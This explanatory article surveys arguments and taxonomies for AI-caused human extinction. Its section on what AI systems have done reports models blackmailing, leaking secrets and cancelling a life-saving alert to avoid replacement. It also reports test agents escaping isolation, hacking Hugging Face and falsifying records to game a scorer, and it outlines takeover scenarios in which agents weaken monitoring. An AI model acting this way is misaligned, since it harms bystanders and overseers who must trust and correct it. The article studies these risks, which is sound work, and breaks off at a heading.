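# How advanced machines could cause human extinction

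## What counts as extinction and how the routes to it are classified

Human extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) is a hypothetical outcome in which advanced machines, or people using them, cause the death of every human being. Hundreds of scientists, developers and public figures have warned of it. The best-known warning is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published in May 2023. Its signatories called reducing this risk a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Brown (2026) reported in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people in the AI industry think the technology could exterminate humanity within the decade.

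People who hear that advanced machines could cause human extinction usually ask "how, exactly?" Critch and Tsimerman (2025) wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* mainly because that question kept coming up in debates on AI policy. The psychologist Steven Pinker is blunter. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), he heads his opening section "Really? Really?" and quotes a scenario from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that scenario, a machine finds people an impediment to spreading its factories and solar panels, kills most of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors in bunkers and submarines. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which doubts most talk of doom, also calls for examining the actual pathways to catastrophe. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and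 Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, takes the danger seriously but still finds most accounts of extinction vague, with few concrete steps between present systems and a threat to the species.

Both camps want a pathway, meaning a causal chain from a starting condition to extinction in which each step is supported by its own argument. To judge a pathway, readers need to know what outcome it is supposed to lead to.

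### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

"The end of humanity" can refer to different outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), which offers definitions rather than data, distinguishes human extinction from irreversible civilisational collapse and permanent human disempowerment.

Human extinction means the death of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. A catastrophe that killed billions of people but left a few thousand alive would not count. If people could no longer have children, extinction would occur only when the last of them died.

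In an irreversible collapse, people survive but permanently lose the ability to restore a viable human civilisation. Recovery would not have to bring back today's governments or technologies. A collapse could last for centuries and still be reversible, so a failure to recover by a particular date would not prove that recovery had become impossible.

Permanent disempowerment is the strangest of the three because humans could survive it in large numbers and live in comfort, even wealth. They would, however, lose any real influence over the course of civilisation and every realistic way of regaining it. Handing decisions to machines is not enough by itself to count as disempowerment, since people often delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the arrangement.

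Collapse and disempowerment can each occur without the other, and without extinction. If people survived in scattered, self-governing farming villages, with no working machines ruling them and no way to return to industry, civilisation would have collapsed without disempowerment or extinction. If a healthy population lived well in a world run by machines but had no say in its direction, humanity would have lost its power while civilisation continued. Extinction need not be preceded by either condition, since a sufficiently fast killing could strike a fully functioning society, but it would end both human civilisation and human influence.

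Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" as the umbrella term for extinction or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. In Sienicki and Sienicki's notation it is the union of the three events:

E = E_bio ∪ E_civ ∪ E_agency

Avoiding an existential catastrophe therefore means avoiding all three events. Because they overlap and may share causes, the chance of avoiding all three is not generally the product of the chances of avoiding each one. Sienicki and Sienicki's formula also counts extinction as existential on the assumption that none of humanity's potential would survive it. Some thinkers would say that part of that potential had survived if machines or altered descendants continued a worthwhile civilisation after the last human died.

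Chin uses "catastrophic risk" for harm on the scale of several million deaths, or for severe disruption of the global political and social order. An argument that such a catastrophe would happen does little to show that humans would go extinct. People are scattered across the planet and depend on modern infrastructure to very different degrees, and some could adapt after their institutions collapsed. Anyone who claims that a process would kill everyone has to explain why none of these factors would let some people survive.

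### Superintelligence, misaligned goals and takeover

Many of the pathways begin with a superintelligence, a machine that does not yet exist and would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including strategy and research. Mastery of one field, such as chess or mathematics, is not enough. The word is also used more loosely in politics, and President Trump uses it for AI in general. When Alexander Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* had to explain that he meant the technical concept.

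A misaligned goal is one that a machine pursues but that its makers or users did not intend. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) retells the two standard illustrations. In one, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised, a superintelligence aims to make as many paper clips as possible. It has reason to get rid of people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paper clips, and because their bodies contain atoms that could become paper clips. In the other, which textbooks credit to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine assigned to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers.

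In both stories, the machine is dangerous even though nobody orders it to kill. The danger comes from instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources or staying in operation, which a system pursues because they help it achieve some other aim. Both stories are thought experiments that illustrate what a misaligned goal would be and how it could kill people. They are not evidence that real systems would behave this way.

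Takeover is the point at which machines hold power that humans can no longer take back, whether or not humans survive. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, an interview from November 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell described a slow and a fast route to it. On the slow route, an office worker teaches an AI system to do his job, firms and governments do the same at every level, and people lose their abilities as they grow more dependent on machines. On the fast route, powerful machines treat humans as a threat and annihilate them. Only the fast route includes extinction, since the slow one ends with machines in charge of people who are still alive.

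### Who, if anyone, meant to kill

The most orderly classification of the routes to extinction comes from Critch, an AI safety researcher at Berkeley, and Tsimerman, a mathematician at Toronto. They sort cases of omnicide, their word for an event that kills all or almost all humans, whether or not anyone intended it.

Their scheme is a decision tree with two questions. The first is whether an intent to kill lay behind the event. If not, the case is unintentional omnicide. If so, the second question is who held the intent: a state, another institution such as a company, an individual or small group, or the AI itself. The resulting five classes cover every case, because there either was an intent to kill or there wasn't, any such intent was held by a human or a machine, and humans act through states, through other organisations, or on their own account.

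One disaster can fit several classes, even though the classes together cover every case. If a government starts a war and an AI system uses the confusion to kill the rest of humanity for its own purposes, both the state and the AI meant to kill. Critch and Tsimerman resolve such overlaps with a "first match" rule, which assigns a scenario to the first class that fits, in the order unintentional, states, institutions, individuals, AI. The war in this example therefore counts as omnicide by a state. Because AI comes last, any scenario that also fits another class is counted there instead, so anyone who used the tree to count scenarios would understate the role of AI.

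"Intent" is also defined broadly here. An omnicide counts as intentional even if whoever caused it meant to kill only some people. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which someone who tries to kill one person but kills another is still a murderer. Similarly, a general who wanted only to destroy an enemy army, but whose war killed almost everyone, has caused an intentional omnicide.

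The hardest boundary to draw is between an AI that intends to kill and a process that kills without intent. Critch and Tsimerman illustrate each class with a short story. In the unintentional story, people starve because machines have covered farmland with solar panels. The AI-intent story ends with machines harvesting living things, including humans, as raw material. Neither ending involves hatred. They differ in whether the deaths are a side effect of the machines' activity or part of it, which could be very hard to establish in a real case.

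Two gaps matter more for extinction. The first is that the definition of omnicide includes the words "almost all". Four of the five stories end with the deaths of most people, of almost everyone, or of "most or all"; only the AI-intent story describes the extermination of those who remain. A scenario can therefore fully count as omnicide even if the species survives, which is not extinction on the strict definition. The second gap is births. Critch and Tsimerman say they do not address extinction through infertility or falling birth rates because they consider killing more abrupt and so more urgent to prevent, and they apologise in case the omission is a conceptual or moral failing. Their tree is therefore exhaustive only for killings and does not cover extinction caused by too few births.

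The tree's forerunner was TASRA, a taxonomy of risks to society that Critch and Russell published in 2023. TASRA also classified risks by whether anyone intended harm, but it did not explicitly address omnicide or consider how many humans contributed to the event.

### How powerful the machine is

A classification by intent doesn't show how capable an AI system must be before a given disaster becomes possible, which a planner would want to know. Turchin and Denkenberger had addressed this in 2018 with a grid in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*. The rows are levels of machine power, from the narrow AI of the time, through a "young" AI slightly above human level, to a "mature" AI that has taken over the Earth. The columns are the agents responsible, including careless humans, malicious humans, AI systems with goals of their own, and groups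 of agents whose interaction does the damage. They counted only human extinction or the end of civilisation as a catastrophe, so they left out outcomes in which humans lose power but civilisation continues.

A selection of their cells gives the idea:

| Power of the AI | Human error | Human malice | AI with unaligned goals | AI aligned with malevolent humans | Interaction of many agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
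| Narrow | Wrong command to a robot army | AI in dangerous biotechnology | (empty) | (empty) | A growing non-human economy |
| Young | (empty) | (empty) | AI kills humans for world domination | A doomsday weapon for blackmail | Robots replace humans |
| Mature | (empty) | (empty) | The paper-clip maximiser | "Evil AI" | A cold war between two AIs |

The two axes make practical sense. AI's power tends to grow with time, so a row roughly indicates how long people have to prepare. A column shows whether prevention should target scientists, states, society as a whole or the machine. Turchin and Denkenberger's main claim, reflected in which cells are empty, is that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different levels of power. The main danger comes from human mistakes or malice while AI is weak, and from the machine's own goals later on. The grid's dates reflect expectations at the time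 and drew on a survey in which researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by 2061.

The grid also makes distinctions that a tree built on intent does not. Turchin and Denkenberger give a column to people who "rationally" accept a small chance of disaster in pursuit of profit or fame, citing as an example owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety. Critch and Tsimerman's scheme would put such owners in the unintentional class with a clumsy operator and a runaway economy, although the remedies for the three have little in common. Another column in the grid covers catastrophes that happen because no AI exists to prevent them.

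### Sudden and cumulative catastrophe

Kasirzadeh also distinguishes existential risks by how they unfold over time. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, existential risk from superintelligence is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. The philosopher Toby Ord similarly defines a true existential catastrophe as a single decisive moment of failure. Under the accumulative hypothesis, which Kasirzadeh offers as an alternative, many less severe disruptions weaken society's resilience over a long period, until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes a collapse with no recovery. She compares this to a frog in slowly heating water and to greenhouse gas emissions, which each seem minor but together change the climate.

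The disruptions Kasirzadeh means are familiar, such as misinformation, biased automated decisions, loss of privacy, malicious use and economic instability. Researchers usually treat these as ethical problems, separate from extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who left Google in 2023 to speak about existential risk, said that year that his concerns differed from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider existentially serious. If Kasirzadeh is right, the separation is a mistake, because enough of these smaller harms could together cause extinction.

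Her two hypotheses are similar in that the accumulative one also has a trigger near its end. Part of the dispute with Ord is therefore about whether the catastrophe is that final trigger or the long weakening that made it fatal. The accumulative hypothesis leads only to collapse, so an account of extinction must also explain how the survivors die.

Chin divides the risks more finely, describing each along seven dimensions, including intent, whether the source is human or machine, whether one agent or several are involved, and whether the harm arises because a system does something too well or because it fails. Chin also treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The same survey of earlier overviews finds their choice of categories fairly subjective. That seems fair, because people will choose categories that suit their purpose, such as sorting by agent to decide whom to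 regulate or by speed if they are worried about warning time.

### Why, by what means, and with what survivors

These schemes mostly classify causes. To judge whether everyone would die, a reader needs to know why a machine or process would end humanity, by what means, and whether anyone would survive. The *AI 2027* scenario that Pinker quotes covers all three in a few lines: people are in the way, biological weapons kill most of them, and drones find and kill the rest. Each part could fail while the others held. A machine might have the motive but lack the weapons, or it might be able to kill nearly everyone but have no reason to spend effort on a few thousand people who pose no threat. A process such as an economy that stops feeding people has no motive, so the "why" in that case is a matter of incentives.

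Russell's fast route shows how easily separate questions about motive, method and survivors can be confused. He told NDTV that machines with a better grasp of physics and chemistry might block the sun's radiation for a few days or remove the oxygen from the air. Either would leave no survivors, because nobody could hide from it. But the motive he gives, a perceived threat, is not evidence that either is physically possible. He also suggests that humans might not understand how the machines did it, which may be reasonable to expect of a superintelligence but means that humans can't test the claim today.

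The question of survivors is most often skipped. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer argued that extinction would be harder to cause than many people believe. His objection concerns the survivor problem, the difficulty of killing the last dispersed or isolated people after a catastrophe has killed most. A weapon that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000 alive.

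## Machines that remove humans in pursuit of other goals

A weapon's ability to reach the last 800,000 people matters only if somebody or something has a reason to use it. The oldest proposed reason is that a machine might kill people, or let them die, because doing so would help it with an unrelated task.

### Aims, means and obstacles

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that AI systems with harmless goals can still cause harm. He expected sufficiently advanced systems to share certain "drives", including drives to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He argued that designers would have to take care to prevent the resulting harm.

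In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned this into two claims. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A machine could be very skilled in this sense and have no final goal except counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or making paper clips, his best-known example.

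Bostrom disagrees with people who think a sufficiently intelligent being would see what is right and act on it. He argues that even if moral facts exist, and move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp them. His thesis is about what is possible, and he says it doesn't settle how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal. It therefore can't show that a machine trained on human writing would end up with an alien goal.

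Bostrom's second claim, the instrumental convergence thesis, is that machines with many different final goals would have reason to pursue the same instrumental goals. A machine whose goal concerns the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on survival. It also has a reason to stop people changing its goal, because with a different goal it would no longer work towards the present one. Bostrom allows for exceptions, such as a machine rewriting its own goals so that others could trust its promises.

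Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* extended this reasoning to machines killing humans. According to Gallow's summary in *Instrumental Divergence*, even a machine that wanted only to calculate digits of pi would often have the same reasons as the paper-clip machine to get rid of people, because they could threaten it and because it could use them as raw material. Bostrom hedged, writing that one could "begin to see the outlines" of an argument for catastrophe as the default outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early proponent, says outright that building a superhuman AI under anything like present conditions would most likely kill everyone.

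Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued this at book length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), which disputes their reasoning, summarises it as follows: power, resources and removing obstacles help with any goal. Human goals are unlikely to match the machine's perfectly, so humans become obstacles. Because the machine is superintelligent, it will already have acquired the power to get rid of them. The last step is an assumption about the machine's abilities, which the argument about its motives does not support.

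### Threat, habitat and side effect

The argument covers three different ways of dying, and they don't all reach the same people.

A machine might kill people because they could switch it off, change its goal or build a rival. This reason hardly applies to people who lack the means to do these things, such as those in a remote farming village, and it weakens as the machine gains power.

A machine might also take resources that people need to survive. In Critch and Tsimerman's starvation scenario, farmland is worth more for solar panels than for crops. The machines can starve a village without attacking it, but only if they expand as far as its fields. How many people die depends on where the expansion stops.

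Machines could also kill people as a side effect of pursuing other goals, without treating them as a threat or trying to take anything they have. Critch and Tsimerman mention pollution that poisons humans but not machines. In their story it builds up only in some regions, which would leave survivors elsewhere. Heat would be harder to escape, because almost all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, and a large enough industry would warm the whole planet.

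### How much industry would overheat the Earth

Human energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times to equal the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Sunlight arrives above the atmosphere at about 1,361 watts per square metre, according to Greg Kopp and Judith Lean's *A new, lower value of total solar irradiance* (2011). The Earth intercepts it over a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres and reflects about 30 per cent, so it absorbs roughly 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts. Humans used about 620 exajoules of energy in 2023, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2024), which is an average of 2 × 10¹³ watts. The Earth therefore absorbs about 6,000 times as much power as humans use.

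Trouble would begin well before that. A planet at a steady temperature radiates as much energy as it receives, and the energy it radiates rises with the fourth power of its temperature. The Earth now radiates to space as if it were at about 255 kelvin, roughly 33 degrees colder than its surface, which greenhouse gases keep warm. If industry adds heat equal to a fraction *f* of absorbed sunlight, the new radiating temperature is

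T = 255 K × (1 + f)^(1/4)

For 10 per cent this gives 261 kelvin, a rise of about 6 degrees.

| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use compared with today | Doublings needed | Rise in radiating temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 times | 5.9 | 0.6 K |
| 10% | 600 times | 9.2 | 6 K |
| 40% | 2,400 times | 11.2 | 22 K |
| 100% | 6,000 times | 12.6 | 48 K |

These figures leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour and melting ice, which would add to the warming. Six degrees of warming would be disastrous but probably wouldn't kill everyone, since people already live in climates that differ by much more. Two or three further doublings would make most of the planet uninhabitable without artificial cooling.

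How soon this could happen depends almost entirely on the growth rate. At 2 per cent a year, energy use doubles every 35 years and would take more than three centuries to reach the 10 per cent mark. If factories run by machines built more factories and doubled their output every year, they would reach it in about nine years. No industry has ever sustained that rate for long, and it is unknown whether one could.

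The amount of warming also depends on the energy source. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway. By the same formula, the Earth would warm by only about 24 degrees even if it reflected no sunlight. An industry that ran on ground-level solar power would therefore endanger people mainly by covering their land. To reach the lower rows of the table, machines would need another source, such as nuclear fusion or sunlight that satellites collected and beamed down.

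### Control first, killing later

The three best-known stories of this kind differ in most details but share an order of events.

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, a fictional American company finds signs that its most capable system is misaligned but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is close behind. The system designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor wins over officials, strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart at humanity's expense, and directs the building of robot factories in special economic zones. By 2030 the robot economy has filled those zones and can expand only into the places where people live. The successor waits until then to release the biological weapons described in the passage that Pinker quotes.

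Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that escapes its developer's control, makes money and recruits human helpers. It causes a pandemic that kills many people and leaves the survivors dependent on AI for medicine and labour, so they expand the machinery Sable needs. Humans go extinct only later, after Sable can operate without them.

Critch and Tsimerman's story of omnicide by AI begins with a social media system that has learned, from imitating people, to try to survive. Humans might switch it off, or die out in a disaster and leave it without electricity, so it bribes and frightens an employee of another company into handing over a more general AI. Together the two systems take over the internet and many of the world's robots. A war follows between people who accept the new rulers and people who don't. The survivors live pleasantly under machine rule while the machines privately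 build an economy that needs no human labour. The machines then start harvesting the biosphere, including humans.

This order makes practical sense because a machine that killed the people who run power stations, mines and chip factories would soon stop working unless it had replacements for all of them. This pathway therefore requires a self-sufficient machine industry. People could see much of it being built, although in Critch and Tsimerman's story the survivors no longer have the power to investigate.

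The order also weakens the motive of removing a threat, because people are no longer much of one by the time the machines can safely kill everyone. In *AI 2027* the machines want land, and in Critch and Tsimerman's story they want building materials and fuel. In both, whether the machines finally kill everyone depends on how much they value those resources when they already control nearly everything else.

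### From useful to sought

Philosophers have mostly gone after an earlier link, the inference from "power would be useful" to "the machine will seek it".

Gallow points out that something can be useful to have without being rational to pursue. Being a billionaire would help him with many of his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Hoarding resources first would only delay a machine asked to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible.

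To test the thesis, he imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Her desires assign a number to each way the world could be, higher if she likes it more. He asks which choices would be rational for her more often than chance would predict. He finds modest biases towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve her desires or keep more options open later. He finds no such bias towards survival, resources, new technology or improving her own intelligence. He thinks this gives at best weak support to the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome.

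Gallow's assumption that machines have random desires favors Bostrom in one way, because it leaves out the possibility that training a machine for a task makes it more likely to want that task. The assumption is also unrealistic, and one reply, *The Veto Variable* (2026), exploits this by deriving the direction of a machine's incentive from premises about persistence instead. It treats the human ability to override a machine as a disadvantage to the machine whatever its goal. But it concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what a machine will do. This matters because almost any machine might have some reason to dislike being overridden, but extinction requires that reason to outweigh every reason against killing billions of people.

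*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) takes a middle position. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals but doubts that it predicts much, because often nobody can tell which of a machine's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for a machine with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The argument is therefore more informative about the machines in extinction scenarios, which nobody can yet test, than about today's systems.

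Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The weakest is that power would help with many goals. A stronger one is that many intelligent agents will pursue it. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they will pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity, though this need not mean extinction. Most people want money, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, partly because most find the idea unappealing. Those who argue that power-seeking machines threaten humanity need the strongest claim, but Thorstad thinks they have argued only for the weaker two.

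He looks closely at a mathematical case that Alexander Turner and colleagues made in 2021. They modelled an agent that moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and defined the power of a state *s* as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the value of the best plan starting from *s*. R(s) is the reward for *s* itself, which they subtract because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and E averages over uncertainty about what the rewards are. They proved that if the futures available from state A include a relabelled copy of all those available from state B, then at least as many ways of shuffling the rewards give A more power than B as give B more power than A. A machine that has been switched off stays in one state for ever, so most shufflings favour staying on.

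Thorstad replies with a slightly different model, in which the machine has a "Dreamland" instead of an off switch. Dreamland is a large closed network of harmless states in which the machine does nothing but count sheep. With enough states in Dreamland, the same theorem implies that most machines would tend to go there and stay. That would make the danger easy to fix, unless a clever machine would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike. In that case, counting a machine's options is not a good guide to what it will do.

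He also doubts that we can learn anything about a real machine by shuffling rewards. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Because there are many crimes he could commit against her, most shufflings of his values would favour one of them, but that doesn't make him any likelier to commit one. The same is true of a machine if its training reliably gives it decent values. Whether training does that is an empirical question, which the theorem doesn't cover.

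Others have questioned smaller parts of the argument. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. Goal preservation was the only item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirmed. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's case needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that the existing accounts don't support his conclusion about the danger. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to the picture of a machine with one overriding goal. It notes that a language model generates its answers partly at random from plausible continuations of a conversation, based on everything said so far.

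That is a fair description of a chatbot, but it is less accurate for software agents that work on a task for days. Researchers can now observe how these agents behave.

### What AI systems have done so far

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known experiments in 2025. *Agentic Misalignment* gave 16 models from several developers the job of reading a fictional company's emails and let them send messages without approval. In the main scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that day. Its instructions included promoting American interests, a goal the company was abandoning. Nobody told it to do anything harmful. The emails implied that honest persuasion had failed and that nobody else could help.

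In one variation, the researchers removed the conflict over goals but kept the threat of replacement. In another, a supposed competitor asked for secret documents, and the model had a conflicting goal but faced no threat to its position. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a room and would die unless an automatic alert brought help, and the model could cancel the alert. Each figure below comes from 100 runs.

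| Model | Blackmail, goal conflict and threat | Blackmail, threat only | Leaking secrets, goal conflict only | Cancelling the alert, goal conflict and threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% | left out |

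When the models faced neither a threat nor a conflict, none blackmailed anyone, and only Llama 4 Maverick leaked documents, in 1 per cent of its runs. These pressures evidently caused the behaviour. A direct instruction not to do such things cut Claude Opus 4's blackmail rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

Thorstad doubts that an advanced machine would commit atrocities in pursuit of a badly worded goal. He notes that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, refused for good moral reasons. But several models in Anthropic's experiments described an action as unethical and then took it, and GPT-4o itself resorted to blackmail in 15 runs out of 100. Good moral reasoning evidently does not guarantee good behaviour, although GPT-4o's low rate gives Thorstad's argument some support.

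Anthropic acknowledges that the settings were contrived. Its researchers deliberately gave the models a choice between failure and harm, and they revised the scenarios repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The useful clues were also close together, which may have prompted the models to use them. The rates therefore don't show how often such things would happen in an ordinary office. However, when the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being evaluated. Anthropic said that it knew of no such case in actual use.

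A year later, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited in outside investigators, whose findings are in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI didn't know its agents were carrying out the attack.

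METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer for their tasks worked, not to steal answers. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they tried to get a passing score anyway. They soon had a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to also check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

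This is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. Software with a trivial aim sought information, allies and influence over its own assessment, at the expense of a company unconnected to the test. The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. But they didn't show much attachment to their own survival, and some ended their runs early so that others could learn from the result. Bostrom had anticipated something like this, suggesting that software that can easily copy itself may care more about preserving its goals than about any one copy.

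The agents did not intend to physically hurt anyone. Greenblatt (2026), an investigator from Redwood Research, wrote in a summary titled *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, although they tried to falsify records that the scorer might read. The version on the forum LessWrong describes one agent that refused to take part because it judged the plan malicious. In Thorstad's terms, the agents pursued instrumental goals well past what their makers allowed, but not to a degree that was close to catastrophic.

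METR's investigators inferred the agents' motives largely from the agents' written reasoning, which may not reflect what produced the behaviour. They also relied heavily on AI tools, which they call often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI set the dates and questions they could examine and could remove non-public information from the report.

In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, gives her personal view that the incident was "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She expects that agents will soon be able to sustain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such agents could recruit newer models, weaken the monitoring and gradually gain control of the company's work. If governments and armies had come to depend on the same systems by then, the agents could seize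 hard power. She grants that the agents in July weren't pursuing a long-term plan like this, but she thinks they easily could have if they had been trying to fool human investigators instead of a scorer. She doesn't predict whether the machines would kill anyone after taking power.

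## Whether machines in control would leave humans alive

A machine takeover would not necessarily kill everyone, and researchers who fear one disagree about how many people would survive. Yudkowsky and Soares expect misaligned machines (those without the goals their makers intended) to kill everyone. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the odds of mass death are closer to even. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thinks most takeovers would leave some people alive.

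Both sides accept that machines with all the power and no motive to keep people alive would kill them. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues only for this claim. Greenblatt grants it in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), where he expects that people would then die mainly as a by-product of industrial growth. The two sides disagree about whether machines would have such a motive, and whether it would outweigh what the machines would lose by keeping people alive.

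### The price of sunlight

An ambitious superintelligence might eventually build a Dyson sphere, a hypothetical shell of collectors around the Sun that would capture nearly all its light. The Earth would freeze unless the machine left a gap. At a distance *d*, the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². A planet of radius *R* blocks a disc of area πR², so the Earth's share is

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

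The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which the Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷. If a machine surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap to let sunlight reach the Earth would reduce the energy it collected by less than a billionth.

Some "effective accelerationists", who want companies to develop AI as fast as possible, argue that a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), takes the fraction of the Sun's light that reaches Earth and applies it to the $170 billion fortune of Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate. The result is $77, and Arnault will not give you $77 just because he can afford it. He might if he wanted to, but his wealth alone is little reason to expect it.

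Yudkowsky adds that a machine that wanted people alive wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Growing their food and keeping them warm would take much more, but still a tiny part of the Sun's output.

Soares points out that a machine can use both the Sun's energy and the Earth's living matter, as long as burning the living matter yields more energy than collecting it uses up. The gain would be trivial compared with the Sun's output. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, according to Bar-On, Phillips and Milo's *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018). At about 40 megajoules per kilogram of carbon, burning all of it would release 2 × 10²² joules, which the Sun emits in less than a ten-thousandth of a second.

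A completely indifferent machine would kill everyone for even a tiny gain in resources. Christiano's main objection, made in a comment on Soares's post, is that almost any preference for keeping people alive would outweigh so small a gain. He guessed that killing everyone would give an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources, so even a slight wish for people to live, or to die, would matter more. By his estimate, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend far more than that on protecting the environment or treating fictional characters well.

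### The price of delay

At first, the machines would have only the Earth's materials to build with. Expanding as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, so sparing people would mean expanding more slowly. Christiano guesses that the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

Machines with very large ambitions would lose something by delaying their expansion to keep humans alive, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Greenblatt puts the loss at probably well under a billionth of everything the machines could ultimately have. In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he says they might keep the delay short by expanding at full speed until they could build shelters, pausing while they moved people in, and then carrying on. He thinks the pause would probably last less than a month. Keeping the Earth habitable, by doing more of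 the building in space, would mean a longer delay, probably less than a year and at most about three.

These figures assume that the machines are patient. Greenblatt says slight concern for people might not save them if a machine would lose much more than a millionth of what it values by waiting a month. A machine that valued next year's results just 1 per cent less than this year's would far exceed that threshold, because it would count a month's delay as a loss of about 0.08 per cent, or 800 millionths. But Greenblatt notes that impatient machines would also have less reason to take over and more reason to accept a deal from humans.

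The figures are also based on the assumption that no rival is gaining ground. Suppose two groups of machines each double their industry every year, and one of them stops growing for a month to shelter people. From then on it will be about 6 per cent smaller than the other. If they double every month, it will be half the other's size. The delay would make almost no difference to the machines as a whole, but it could cause the group that stopped to lose a war.

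Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after a takeover, the most likely cause is a long fight over resources. Soares doesn't expect such fights, because he thinks one AI could fairly easily gain a decisive lead. In that case, a dominant AI with some concern for people would be free to act on that concern.

### What slight concern would be concern for

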